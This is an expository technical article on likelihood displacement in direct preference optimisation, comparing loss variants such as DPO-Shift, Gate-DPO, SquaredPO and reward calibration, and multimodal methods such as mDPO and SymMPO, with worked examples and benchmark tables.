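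The last column shows why the effect is less direct in DPO. If C is the chosen token and D the rejected one, pushing C up and pushing D down change the score of every other token by equal and opposite amounts. These side effects cancel, and C gains probability. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text after the first difference, so the side effects cancel only in part. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this setting.

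They prove that a single push against one output lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. They also find that the squeeze tends to be stronger, though this isn't guaranteed, when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, as pretrained models usually do, and when the rejected output is very unlikely to begin with.

Off-policy responses often meet the second condition. At the start of training, the weight in the DPO gradient is the same for every pair, however improbable the rejected response is, so it does not prevent the harm. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason training on the model's own responses tends to work better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes harm in models that take images as input to the same kind of rejected response.

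In experiments with language models, Ren and Sutherland found that the chosen response rarely became less likely during SFT but did during DPO, and that the decline was worse after longer SFT. They also tracked a range of responses similar to the chosen or the rejected one, and none became more likely during DPO. This is evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the chosen response loses probability only to close paraphrases of itself.

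In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured where the lost probability went. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Responses | Change in log-likelihood after DPO |
|---|---|
| Model's most likely output | +5.85 |
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |

The unrelated responses fell even more than the rejected ones, which is consistent with the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland had proposed an extended form of SFT as a remedy. It reduced the fall for unrelated responses to 20.27 but made little difference to the chosen responses, which still fell by 12.20.

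Squeezing can occur in any training that lowers the probability of certain outputs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. Whether squeezing is harmful depends on which output gains probability. If the model's most likely answer is correct, squeezing makes the model more consistent but less varied. If that answer is wrong or repetitive, the model will give it more often.

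### A less likely chosen response can accompany better output

Developers have used DPO successfully on many models despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses once it reaches a target. They tried six settings of each loss's main constant. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

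The best results usually came from intermediate values of the chosen likelihood and of the gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods. Increasing either one did not reliably improve the answers. A single-peaked curve fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line did. With DPO and IPO, the settings that produced the widest gaps often led to worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

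Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a moderate fall in likelihood to diversity. Models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood produced more varied text, and early in training their win probability also rose. They also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, over the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose, which suggests that the chosen responses were losing probability to other plausible words. It later fell as the model concentrated on a few tokens again, a pattern that resembles squeezing, and win probability often began to fall at about the same point. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, and the answers became more random.

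On two sets of trivia-style questions, however, models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood answered more accurately. A model can move away from the dataset's answer to an open-ended request and still do well, because such requests have many good answers, whereas factual questions have few.

These are correlations across training settings, so they don't show that lowering the likelihood caused the improvement. The judge was a reward model rather than a group of people, and its scores may reflect the same preferences as the training data. The results still show that the likelihood of a fixed set of chosen responses is a poor measure of quality on its own. For off-policy data, this likelihood partly measures how closely the model imitates other models' wording.

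The push against rejected responses may be part of what makes DPO useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push from the push towards chosen responses. It finds that the push against rejected responses had no clear effect on outputs for familiar kinds of prompt but did influence outputs for unfamiliar kinds later in training, which might help to explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. But more of this push is not always better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with three losses and models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, meaning that the training objective kept improving while output quality got worse.

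### Conditions for harm

Whether the lost probability does harm probably depends most on how many answers are acceptable. If a prompt has thousands of good answers, probability that leaves one has a good chance of moving to another, but if only one answer or one kind of behaviour is acceptable, most of the alternatives are failures. This would explain why lower likelihoods went with worse factual recall but not with worse open-ended writing. It also fits the tool-calling experiments mentioned earlier, since a tool call, such as one to an airline's booking system, has to be almost exactly right, and in those experiments a positive implicit reward for the chosen response was a good sign.

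Harm is also more likely when the two responses match on the property developers care about. Training on a pair of refusals can improve the tone of the model's refusals, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer refusing over complying. Pairs of correct solutions to a mathematics problem may have the same weakness, although the refusal experiment doesn't test this. Such pairs become more common as a model improves, because more of its sampled responses are acceptable. Rebuilding a dataset with responses from a stronger model may therefore be risky, even if the original worked well for a weaker one.

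When rejected responses are already very unlikely, the harm depends mostly on which response the model rates most likely, because squeezing raises that response's probability whether or not it is good. Long training runs and high learning rates increase the risk in every case, because they move more probability after the model has learned the useful part of the preference.

It is less clear how often these conditions cause harm in current models. The refusal experiment used models from 2024 with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and Mouiche and Bahi also used older models, with at most 7 billion. Results for newer models are mixed and less direct. DPO raised the average benchmark scores of both Apertus models, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model became more than twice as likely to side with a mistaken user. Catastrophic displacement could produce this kind of side effect, but a change in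 behaviour alone does not establish the cause. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they call for a search for other settings where it occurs.

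## Which changes to the loss keep the chosen response likely?

Several small changes to the DPO loss make the likelihood of the chosen response fall less, and some make it rise. They either train the model more strongly towards the chosen response or less strongly against the rejected one. Most of them also make the gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods grow less, and they improve a model's outputs mainly in runs where ordinary DPO makes them worse.

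The earlier one-step example helps to compare them. There the chosen gradient had a squared length of 4, the rejected gradient had a squared length of 9, and their dot product was 5. If the two pushes have separate weights d₊ and d₋, one step gives

change in chosen log-likelihood = 4 × d₊ − 5 × d₋

change in rejected log-likelihood = 5 × d₊ − 9 × d₋

In DPO both weights are equal. With both set to 1, the gap grows by 3 while the chosen response falls by 1.

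### Pushing harder on the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(chosen | x)

This adds λ to d₊ and leaves d₋ unchanged. If λ is half the DPO weight, d₊ becomes 1.5. The chosen response then rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 1.5, so the gap grows by 2.5.

The SFT term gains influence during training because its weight, λ, is constant while DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows. With beta at 0.1, the DPO weight is 0.05 at the start and 0.012 at a margin of 2. An SFT weight of 0.025 is therefore half the DPO weight at the start and about twice the DPO weight at a margin of 2. At that margin, d₊ is about three times d₋, and both responses in the example become more likely. If d₊ exceeded four times d₋, the gap would narrow, because a push that raises the chosen response by 4 raises the rejected one by 5.

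The same drift occurs in real training runs. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) combines an SFT term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. Chen, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) that CPO often made both the chosen and rejected responses more likely.

An SFT term adds one hyperparameter and almost no computation. It was one of the remedies that prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. But as with any SFT, the model also learns to imitate mediocre chosen responses.

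DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced with their Smaug models, acts only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(reward margin − λ × beta × shortfall)

shortfall = the larger of 0 and log π_ref(chosen | x) − log π(chosen | x)

This loss is higher for the earlier Model 1, where the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 10, than for Model 2, where it had risen. With λ at 1, the penalty halves Model 1's margin and raises its loss from 0.127 to 0.313, while Model 2's loss stays at 0.127.

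When the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, DPO-Positive applies a penalty that multiplies the weight on the chosen response's log-probability by 1 + λ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Training starts from the reference model, so the first step is the same as in DPO, and the chosen response can become less likely before the penalty takes effect. Even with the penalty active, the loss can keep falling while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected response's log-probability falls by more than 1 + λ times as much.

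Cal-DPO sets a target for each response's implicit reward. Mouiche and Bahi describe it as the DPO loss plus two squared errors, which pull the chosen response's reward towards ½ and the rejected response's towards −½. With beta at 0.1, meeting these targets means the chosen response's log-likelihood rises by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 5.

### DPO-Shift: pushing less on the rejected response

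Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(chosen implicit reward − f × rejected implicit reward)

At the start of training this leaves d₊ at its DPO value and multiplies d₋ by f. The table continues the one-step example.

| f | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
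| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

At f = 0.75, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one still becomes less likely, but the gap between them grows by 2 instead of 3. At f = 0.95, the change to the loss is too small to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. At f = 0.5, both responses become more likely.

The factor also makes the loss depend on the absolute levels of the two likelihoods. When f is 0.75, the loss is 0.252 for Model 1 and 0.160 for Model 2, so training now favours the model with the more likely chosen response.

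Yang and colleagues prove that the trade-off in the table is general. They compare one DPO-Shift step with one DPO step from the same weights. For a small step,

difference in chosen log-likelihood = (1 − f) × u₁

difference in reward accuracy = (1 − f) × u₂

where u₁ is a weighted average of g₊ · g₋ over the pairs, and u₂ is a weighted average of g₊ · g₋ − |g₋|². Reward accuracy here means a smoothed version of the share of pairs with a positive margin. In the example, the chosen response gains 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 compared with DPO, and the change in the gap is smaller by 0.25 × (9 − 5) = 1. The theorem treats the factor σ(−margin) as the same for both losses, which is exact at the start of training and approximate later.

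Yang and colleagues measured gradients for Llama 3-8B after SFT, on the UltraFeedback test pairs, to find the signs of u₁ and u₂. u₁ was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and u₂ was negative for 81.7%. (The appendix describes the 81.7% as positive, but this is probably a slip, because the average was strongly negative.) So for most pairs, a smaller f raises the chosen likelihood and slows the growth of the gap.

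The averages were 4.84 × 10⁸ for the first term and −4.28 × 10⁹ for the second. The first includes a factor of one half that the second lacks, so the averages suggest that the gap shrinks by about 4.4 units for each unit that the chosen response gains. This estimate treats each pair in isolation, and pairs with very large gradients probably dominate it.

When g₊ · g₋ is negative, the theorem implies that an f above 1 would improve both quantities. Using such an f for a whole dataset is risky, since Llama 3-8B trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing f separately for each pair according to the sign of its dot product, but leave this to future work.

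The experiments trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on the UltraFeedback and Capybara datasets, with fixed values of f from 0.5 to 0.99. In other runs, f rose or fell steadily between a minimum and 1. Smaller values of f gave higher chosen likelihoods and lower reward accuracy, as the theorem predicts. On Llama, even f = 0.99 clearly raised the chosen likelihoods, by more than the one-step example would suggest, and left reward accuracy nearly unchanged.

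DPO-Shift does not keep the chosen response likely in every model. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M, the chosen log-likelihood fell almost as much as it did with DPO.

### How large should each push be?

Chen and colleagues derive the same general one-step equation as Yuan and colleagues, for any loss that depends only on the two log-likelihoods. They call it an incentive-score decomposition, where the incentives are the weights d₊ and d₋ and the scores are the gradients. If the gradients overlap, so that their cosine is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise when

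cosine × |g₋| / |g₊| ≤ d₊ / d₋ ≤ (1 / cosine) × |g₋| / |g₊|

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the example, the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.83, so the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so both responses become less likely. DPO-Shift's initial ratio is 1.33 with f = 0.75, which is inside the band, and 2 with f = 0.5, which is above it. The band narrows as the gradients' directions become more similar. With the same lengths and a cosine of 0.98, it would run only from 1.47 to 1.53.

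Some newer losses give each response its own term, so the two weights can change independently. In DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, d₊ is σ(−change in chosen log-likelihood) and d₋ is σ(change in rejected log-likelihood), with both changes measured from the reference model. Both weights start at 0.5, so the first step has the same direction as in DPO. Once the chosen log-likelihood has fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 4, the weights are 0.73 and 0.018. Their ratio of about 41 is far above the band, so both log-likelihoods start to rise again. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DIL-BCE kept the ratio inside the band. However, the ratio left the band on Pythia-2.8B with DDRO, another loss of this kind, so separate terms are not enough by themselves.

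To keep the ratio inside the band, Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which works with any of these losses. It rescales the two pushes so that the ratio is |g₋| / |g₊|, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Both pushes then have the same length, so the chosen response can't fall in one step, as an earlier section showed. Applied to DPO in the example, calibration changes the weights to 1.22 and 0.82. The chosen response rises by 0.8, the rejected one falls by 1.2, and the gap grows by 2.0.

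The practical version estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer, or from the last adapter layers when training uses LoRA, and smooths the ratio over many steps, so single pairs can still fall outside the band. The theory also leaves out the effects of other pairs and of the Adam optimiser. Even so, calibrated runs on models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B spent more of their training time with the chosen response's likelihood stable or rising and the rejected response's likelihood falling. Calibration increased training time from 11 to 11.4 hours for Mistral-7B with LoRA, and from 50 to 59 minutes for Pythia-410M when all its weights were trained.

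### Gradient-Gated DPO

The squeezing effect is strongest when training pushes down a response that is already very unlikely. DPO-Shift applies the same f to every pair at a given step, so it weakens useful pushes as much as harmful ones. Gradient-Gated DPO, or Gate-DPO, replaces f with a gate g that Mouiche and Bahi compute separately for each rejected response:

loss = −log σ(chosen implicit reward − g × rejected implicit reward)

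g = σ(α × (s − τ))

Here s summarises how likely the rejected response's tokens are under the model. In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, τ is 0.10 and α is 50. The gate g is then 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. For a 300-token response, s reaches 0.1 at a log-likelihood of about −691. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, so it can't lower the loss by manipulating the gate.

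The token-level version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which picks out a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide. With its default τ of 0.005, g never drops below 0.44, so this version is a milder intervention, close to DPO-Shift with an f that varies between 0.44 and 1.

Gating also strengthens the push towards the chosen response, because reducing the rejected response's contribution makes the margin smaller. Suppose beta is 0.1, the chosen response has not moved and the rejected one has fallen by 40. DPO's margin is 4, and the factor σ(−margin) is 0.018. With a gate of 0.44, the margin is 1.76 and the factor is about 0.15, so the push is eight times as strong.

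If the gate closes far enough, the rejected response can become more likely. In the one-step example, a gate of 0.44 makes the chosen response rise by 1.8 and the rejected one by 1.0. Mouiche and Bahi attribute a small rise in the rejected likelihood in some LLaMA-7B runs to this effect.

The earlier Pythia-410M results, for DPO with and without extended SFT, are part of a wider comparison of methods. All values are changes in log-likelihood since SFT.

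| Method | Gap | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the chosen response's likelihood and prevented most unrelated responses from becoming less likely, but it left a smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses. The smaller gap doesn't fully explain the improvement, since DPO after extended SFT ended with a similar gap and its chosen response still fell by 12. But Cal-DPO did almost as well as Gate-DPO without checking how unlikely each rejected response was. The results therefore support limiting how much training lowers the likelihood of rejected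 responses more than they support Gate-DPO's particular gate.

Across four models and two datasets, ordinary DPO changed the log-likelihood of the chosen response by between −11.90 and +1.13. Gate-DPO increased it in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Gate-DPO is most sensitive to the setting τ, whose best value depends on the model and the data.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The remedies so far adjust the DPO loss directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* instead changes the penalty from which the loss derives. An f-divergence measures the distance between two models by applying a function φ to the ratio t = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) and averaging over the reference model's responses:

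divergence = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) × φ(t)

The function t × log t gives the KL divergence. For a suitable φ with derivative φ′, the derivation of DPO still works and leads to

loss = −log σ(beta × φ′(t of chosen) − beta × φ′(t of rejected))

Earlier work required φ to be convex, meaning its graph curves upwards everywhere. The paper proves that φ need not be convex. If φ is continuous and has a well-behaved derivative, it is enough that φ′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The optimal model then never gives a response zero probability.

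A second condition concerns displacement. The same loss also follows from a weaker penalty that counts only the responses in the dataset, so a model can move probability to other responses without being penalised. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimal model gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability, where c is the value of t that minimises φ. For the KL divergence, c is about 0.37, so the log-likelihood of even the chosen response falls by at least 1.

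The paper therefore calls φ displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. It chooses φ(t) = ½ × (log t)², whose minimum is at 1, and names the resulting method SquaredPO. Displacement resistance is necessary but not sufficient to keep the chosen response likely. For example, suppose beta is 0.1 and the best response outside the dataset has a reward 1 higher than the chosen response. Under the weaker penalty, the chosen log-likelihood at the optimum falls by 11 with the KL function and still falls by about 1.7 with the SquaredPO function.

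In SquaredPO, the implicit reward becomes

beta × (π_ref / π) × log(π / π_ref)

so the effective beta grows as a response becomes less likely. It is 2.7 times as large after a fall of 1 and 148 times as large after a fall of 5. The paper presents this as a safeguard for the chosen response, but the factor applies to the rejected response too. With beta at 0.01, the margin reaches 7.4 when the rejected response has fallen by 5 and the chosen one has not moved. DPO would need to widen the gap by 742 to reach the same margin. Much of the protection probably comes from this early saturation, which leaves little gradient to push either response further. The formula also limits gains, because the implicit reward peaks at a rise of 1 in log-likelihood and then declines. If the chosen response rises further than that, the loss pushes it back down.

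The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on TL;DR for four epochs. Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the shares were 36% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

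### The remedies compared

| Method | What it constrains | Reference model | Extra hyperparameters | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Adds a constant push towards the chosen response | Only for the DPO part of the loss | Weight λ | 8 billion parameters |
| DPO-Positive | Penalises a chosen response below its reference likelihood | Yes | Weight λ | Not in these tests |
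| DPO-Shift | Weakens the push on every rejected response | Yes | Factor f, or a schedule for it | 8 billion |
| Reward calibration | Balances the lengths of the two pushes | Only if the underlying loss uses one | Smoothing constant | 7 billion |
| SquaredPO | Raises the effective beta for responses that have become less likely | Yes | None | 8 billion |
| Gate-DPO | Weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely | Yes | τ, α and, at token level, a percentile | 7 billion |

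The smoothing constant in reward calibration has little effect on benchmark scores. On Pythia-2.8B, values from 0.5 to 0.999 gave average scores between 28.4% and 29.0%, compared with 26.9% without calibration.

### Did the outputs get better?

Yang and colleagues evaluated DPO-Shift on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers a judge model scores from 1 to 10.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
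|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

No fixed f beat DPO on Qwen, but three of the ten values did on Llama. The largest gain on Llama, 0.22, is smaller than the difference between f = 0.9 and f = 0.95, so it could easily be noise.

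The likelihoods changed far more than the scores. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability, was 4.5 on the chosen test responses with f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO. For a 300-token response, that is a log-likelihood difference of more than 400. On MT-Bench, f = 0.95 scored slightly below DPO with Llama and level with it with Qwen.

DPO-Shift did better in a second test, consistently beating DPO when f was close to 1. The judge saw a reference answer from the dataset and had to consider which response was closer to it in meaning. This criterion favours a method designed to keep the dataset's chosen responses likely, so the result is weaker evidence of general quality.

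SquaredPO protected the model during long training but hardly improved it. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

DPO's best result came after one epoch, so stopping early would have avoided the damage without a new loss. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO also scored almost the same on MT-Bench (7.924 and 7.925) and AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted win rates of 29.2% and 29.6%). The experiments used standard DPO settings, which may have put SquaredPO at a disadvantage.

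Reward calibration likewise helped a failing run but not a healthy one. Chen and colleagues report that on Mistral-7B it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, while SimPO stayed at 36.4% with or without it. The size of DPO's gain is doubtful. The uncalibrated DPO model did about as well as guessing on MMLU-Pro (11.7%, with ten options for most questions) and ARC (22.7%, with four for most). But it also solved 37.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, as many as the healthy models did. A model reduced to guessing should not be able to do that, so a fault in the evaluation may explain part of the gain.

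On Qwen2.5-7B, where the DPO run had not failed, calibration raised DPO's average score from 44.8% to 45.3%. The GSM8K score rose by one point with a standard error of 1.3, so the benefit is uncertain even on problems with a single correct answer. The gain was clearer for open-ended requests on Pythia-2.8B, where a judge model preferred the calibrated DPO model's answers 70.6% of the time. It preferred the calibrated DIL-BCE model's answers only 51.4% of the time, but DIL-BCE already kept the chosen response stable without calibration.

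To evaluate Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi used GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to compare gated methods with their ungated counterparts on Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B. The gated version won more often in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. However, every comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the 32 results are far from independent. A 60% win rate on 30 prompts is 18 wins and 12 losses, which could happen by chance.

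## Does DPO teach a vision-language model to use the image?

DPO can reach a low loss on pairs about an image without teaching the model to use the image, because the wording of the two responses often shows which one is better. Losses that also contrast images make this shortcut less useful, and several of them reduce hallucination on benchmarks. It is much less certain that they make the model rely more on the image.

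### The loss with an image in the prompt

Write m for the image and x for the written prompt. The DPO loss is still −log σ(reward margin), and the image simply joins the prompt:

reward margin = beta × { log [π(chosen | m, x) / π_ref(chosen | m, x)] − log [π(rejected | m, x) / π_ref(rejected | m, x)] }

Both responses are conditioned on the same image, so the normalising term Z still cancels. But the loss never compares the gap between the two responses under this image with the gap under a different image or no image. In the invented example below, beta is 0.1 and both trained models start from the same reference model.

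| | Gap with the image | Gap without the image | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 25 | 23 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Model B | 25 | 3 | 2 | 0.127 |

Removing the image barely weakens Model A's preference for the chosen response but greatly weakens Model B's, even though both models have the same loss. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls a preference like Model A's unconditional, because the model learns it from the text alone.

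Suppose a photograph shows a red car. The chosen response describes it as red in one plain sentence, while the rejected response describes it as blue and then speculates about the driver. If chosen responses throughout the dataset tend to be plainer, making plain responses more likely increases the margin on thousands of pairs, whereas learning to read the colour from the image helps on far fewer. Once style alone has raised a pair's margin to 5, the factor σ(−margin), which scales the pair's gradient, has fallen to 0.007, so the pair contributes little to learning the colour.

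### Training with the images removed

To test whether DPO teaches a model to use the image, Wang and colleagues used it to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of responses by 12 vision-language models. As a control, they repeated the training with every image removed.

MMHalBench is a set of 96 questions about images. GPT-4 scores each answer from zero to six and judges whether it contains a hallucination. On this benchmark, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. So the images in the preference data seem to have contributed little to what the model learned from DPO.

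DPO with images achieved little. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two answers. The effect is so small that a modest contribution from the images would be hard to detect with this control. The control also shows only that the models could do equally well without images during preference training, not that the trained models ignored images when answering questions.

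Silkie may be especially prone to the problem because each of the 12 models has its own style of wording. If some of them win most of their comparisons, a model can learn to favour their styles. More data of this kind would not help, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that DPO's results did not improve steadily as they added pairs.

### mDPO: image pairs and an anchor

Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first is an image-pair loss. It keeps the chosen response fixed and contrasts the original image m with a non-matching image m′:

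image-pair loss = −log σ(beta × log [π(chosen | m, x) / π_ref(chosen | m, x)] − beta × log [π(chosen | m′, x) / π_ref(chosen | m′, x)])

If the model ignores the image, the two logarithms are equal and the loss stays at 0.693. Differences in style can't lower the loss, because the response is the same on both sides.

It can still fall for the wrong reason. If the chosen response loses 5 units of log-likelihood with the original image and 25 with the non-matching one, the loss drops to 0.127, although the response has become less likely with the very image it describes. The second addition, the anchor term, counteracts this:

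anchor term = −log σ(implicit reward of the chosen response − δ)

By default the anchor value δ is zero, so the term favours a chosen response that is more likely than under the reference model. With beta at 0.1, the term is 1.31 if the chosen log-likelihood has fallen by 10 and 0.31 if it has risen by 10. The term steadily pushes this likelihood up but does not set a hard floor. mDPO adds all three terms with equal weight.

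Wang and colleagues make the non-matching image by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original. They don't specify whether they keep or remove that part, but they say the result contains too little visual information, which suggests they keep it. They trained Bunny on the same 10,000 pairs as before and also tried each addition separately. The last column gives the share of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object.

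| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image pairs | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

Adding image pairs to DPO raises its MMHalBench score by 0.22, and adding the anchor raises it by 0.08, but adding both raises it by 0.68. This may be because the anchor discourages the model from lowering the image-pair loss in the wrong way.

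The choice of non-matching image also matters. With unrelated photographs instead of crops, the MMHalBench score was still 2.81, but 40.7% of descriptions mentioned an absent object, about as many as with the anchor and no image pairs. A model can easily tell an unrelated photograph from the right one without looking at details. But with crops, a model could learn to give less specific answers when an image is heavily cropped, which would lower the loss without matching words to objects more closely.

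About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question categories, questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture. The score in this category rose from 1.50 to 4.17. The model may have improved by checking premises against the image, but a model that had only become more sceptical would also do well on these questions.

### Fewer hallucinations, fewer objects

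Two other tools help separate accuracy from caution. CHAIR measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, or the share of responses that mention at least one such object. AMBER includes a description task on 1,000 images with annotated objects. This task also measures coverage, the share of those objects that a description mentions. The table gives AMBER results from *MDPO*.

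| Model | Training | Mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIR) | Responses with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 9.8% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 7.9% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 4.9% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 7.4% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 6.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 4.4% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

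For Bunny, mDPO halved the share of absent objects but also lowered coverage by 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call this loss minor, but it would be expected if the model had partly learned to leave out objects it was unsure of. Omission can't fully explain the drop in hallucinations, because LLaVA's hallucinations also fell sharply while its coverage stayed slightly above its starting value.

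### Why Z does not cancel between two images

The image-pair loss looks like DPO with the roles of image and response exchanged, but the derivation of DPO doesn't support it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that Z depends on the image. The full reward is the implicit reward plus beta × log Z, so contrasting one response under two images leaves an offset:

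c = beta × [log Z(m, x) − log Z(m′, x)]

The image-pair loss should therefore be −log σ(u + c), where u is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Methods such as mDPO leave out c, which nobody can compute for a real model.

The omission changes how strongly each pair affects training. Each pair's gradient should be weighted by σ(−(u + c)), but the usual loss weights it by σ(−u). At the start of training u is zero, so the usual loss gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the offset, the weight would be 0.27 for a pair with c = 1 and 0.73 for one with c = −1. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual loss therefore gives too much weight to some images and too little to others.

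The offset is constant during training, however, so leaving it out doesn't reverse the direction of any pair's gradient. The more basic difficulty is that preferences between responses don't determine the level of the rewards for each image, so they don't determine c either. The usual loss is exact only if Z is the same for both images. It may still be useful for training a model to distinguish images, even without DPO's theoretical justification.

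### SymMPO restores the cancellation

Liu and colleagues' method, symmetric multimodal preference optimisation (SymMPO), gives the second image a chosen response of its own. Let y be the chosen response for image m, and y′ the chosen response for a similar image m′. Then

symmetric loss = −log σ(margin of y over y′, given m) − log σ(margin of y′ over y, given m′)

Each margin compares two responses to the same image, so Z cancels in both.

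The symmetry also means that the model can get the loss below its starting value only if its preference changes with the image, because each response is chosen for one image and rejected for the other. If the model ignores the images, a margin of 2 in the first term means a margin of −2 in the second, and the total loss is 0.127 + 2.127 = 2.254. That is higher than the 1.386 at the start of training, when both margins are zero. Penalising preferences that ignore the image may matter more in practice than the cancellation of Z.

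The image m′ is the most similar other image in the dataset according to CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. The full loss also contains ordinary DPO, an anchor term for each of the two chosen responses, and a small penalty that keeps the two margins about equal. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 images and prompts. The last column shows SymMPO without the symmetric loss but with the other terms.

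| Benchmark | Before | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO | SymMPO without symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.53 |
| MMHalBench hallucination rate | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% |
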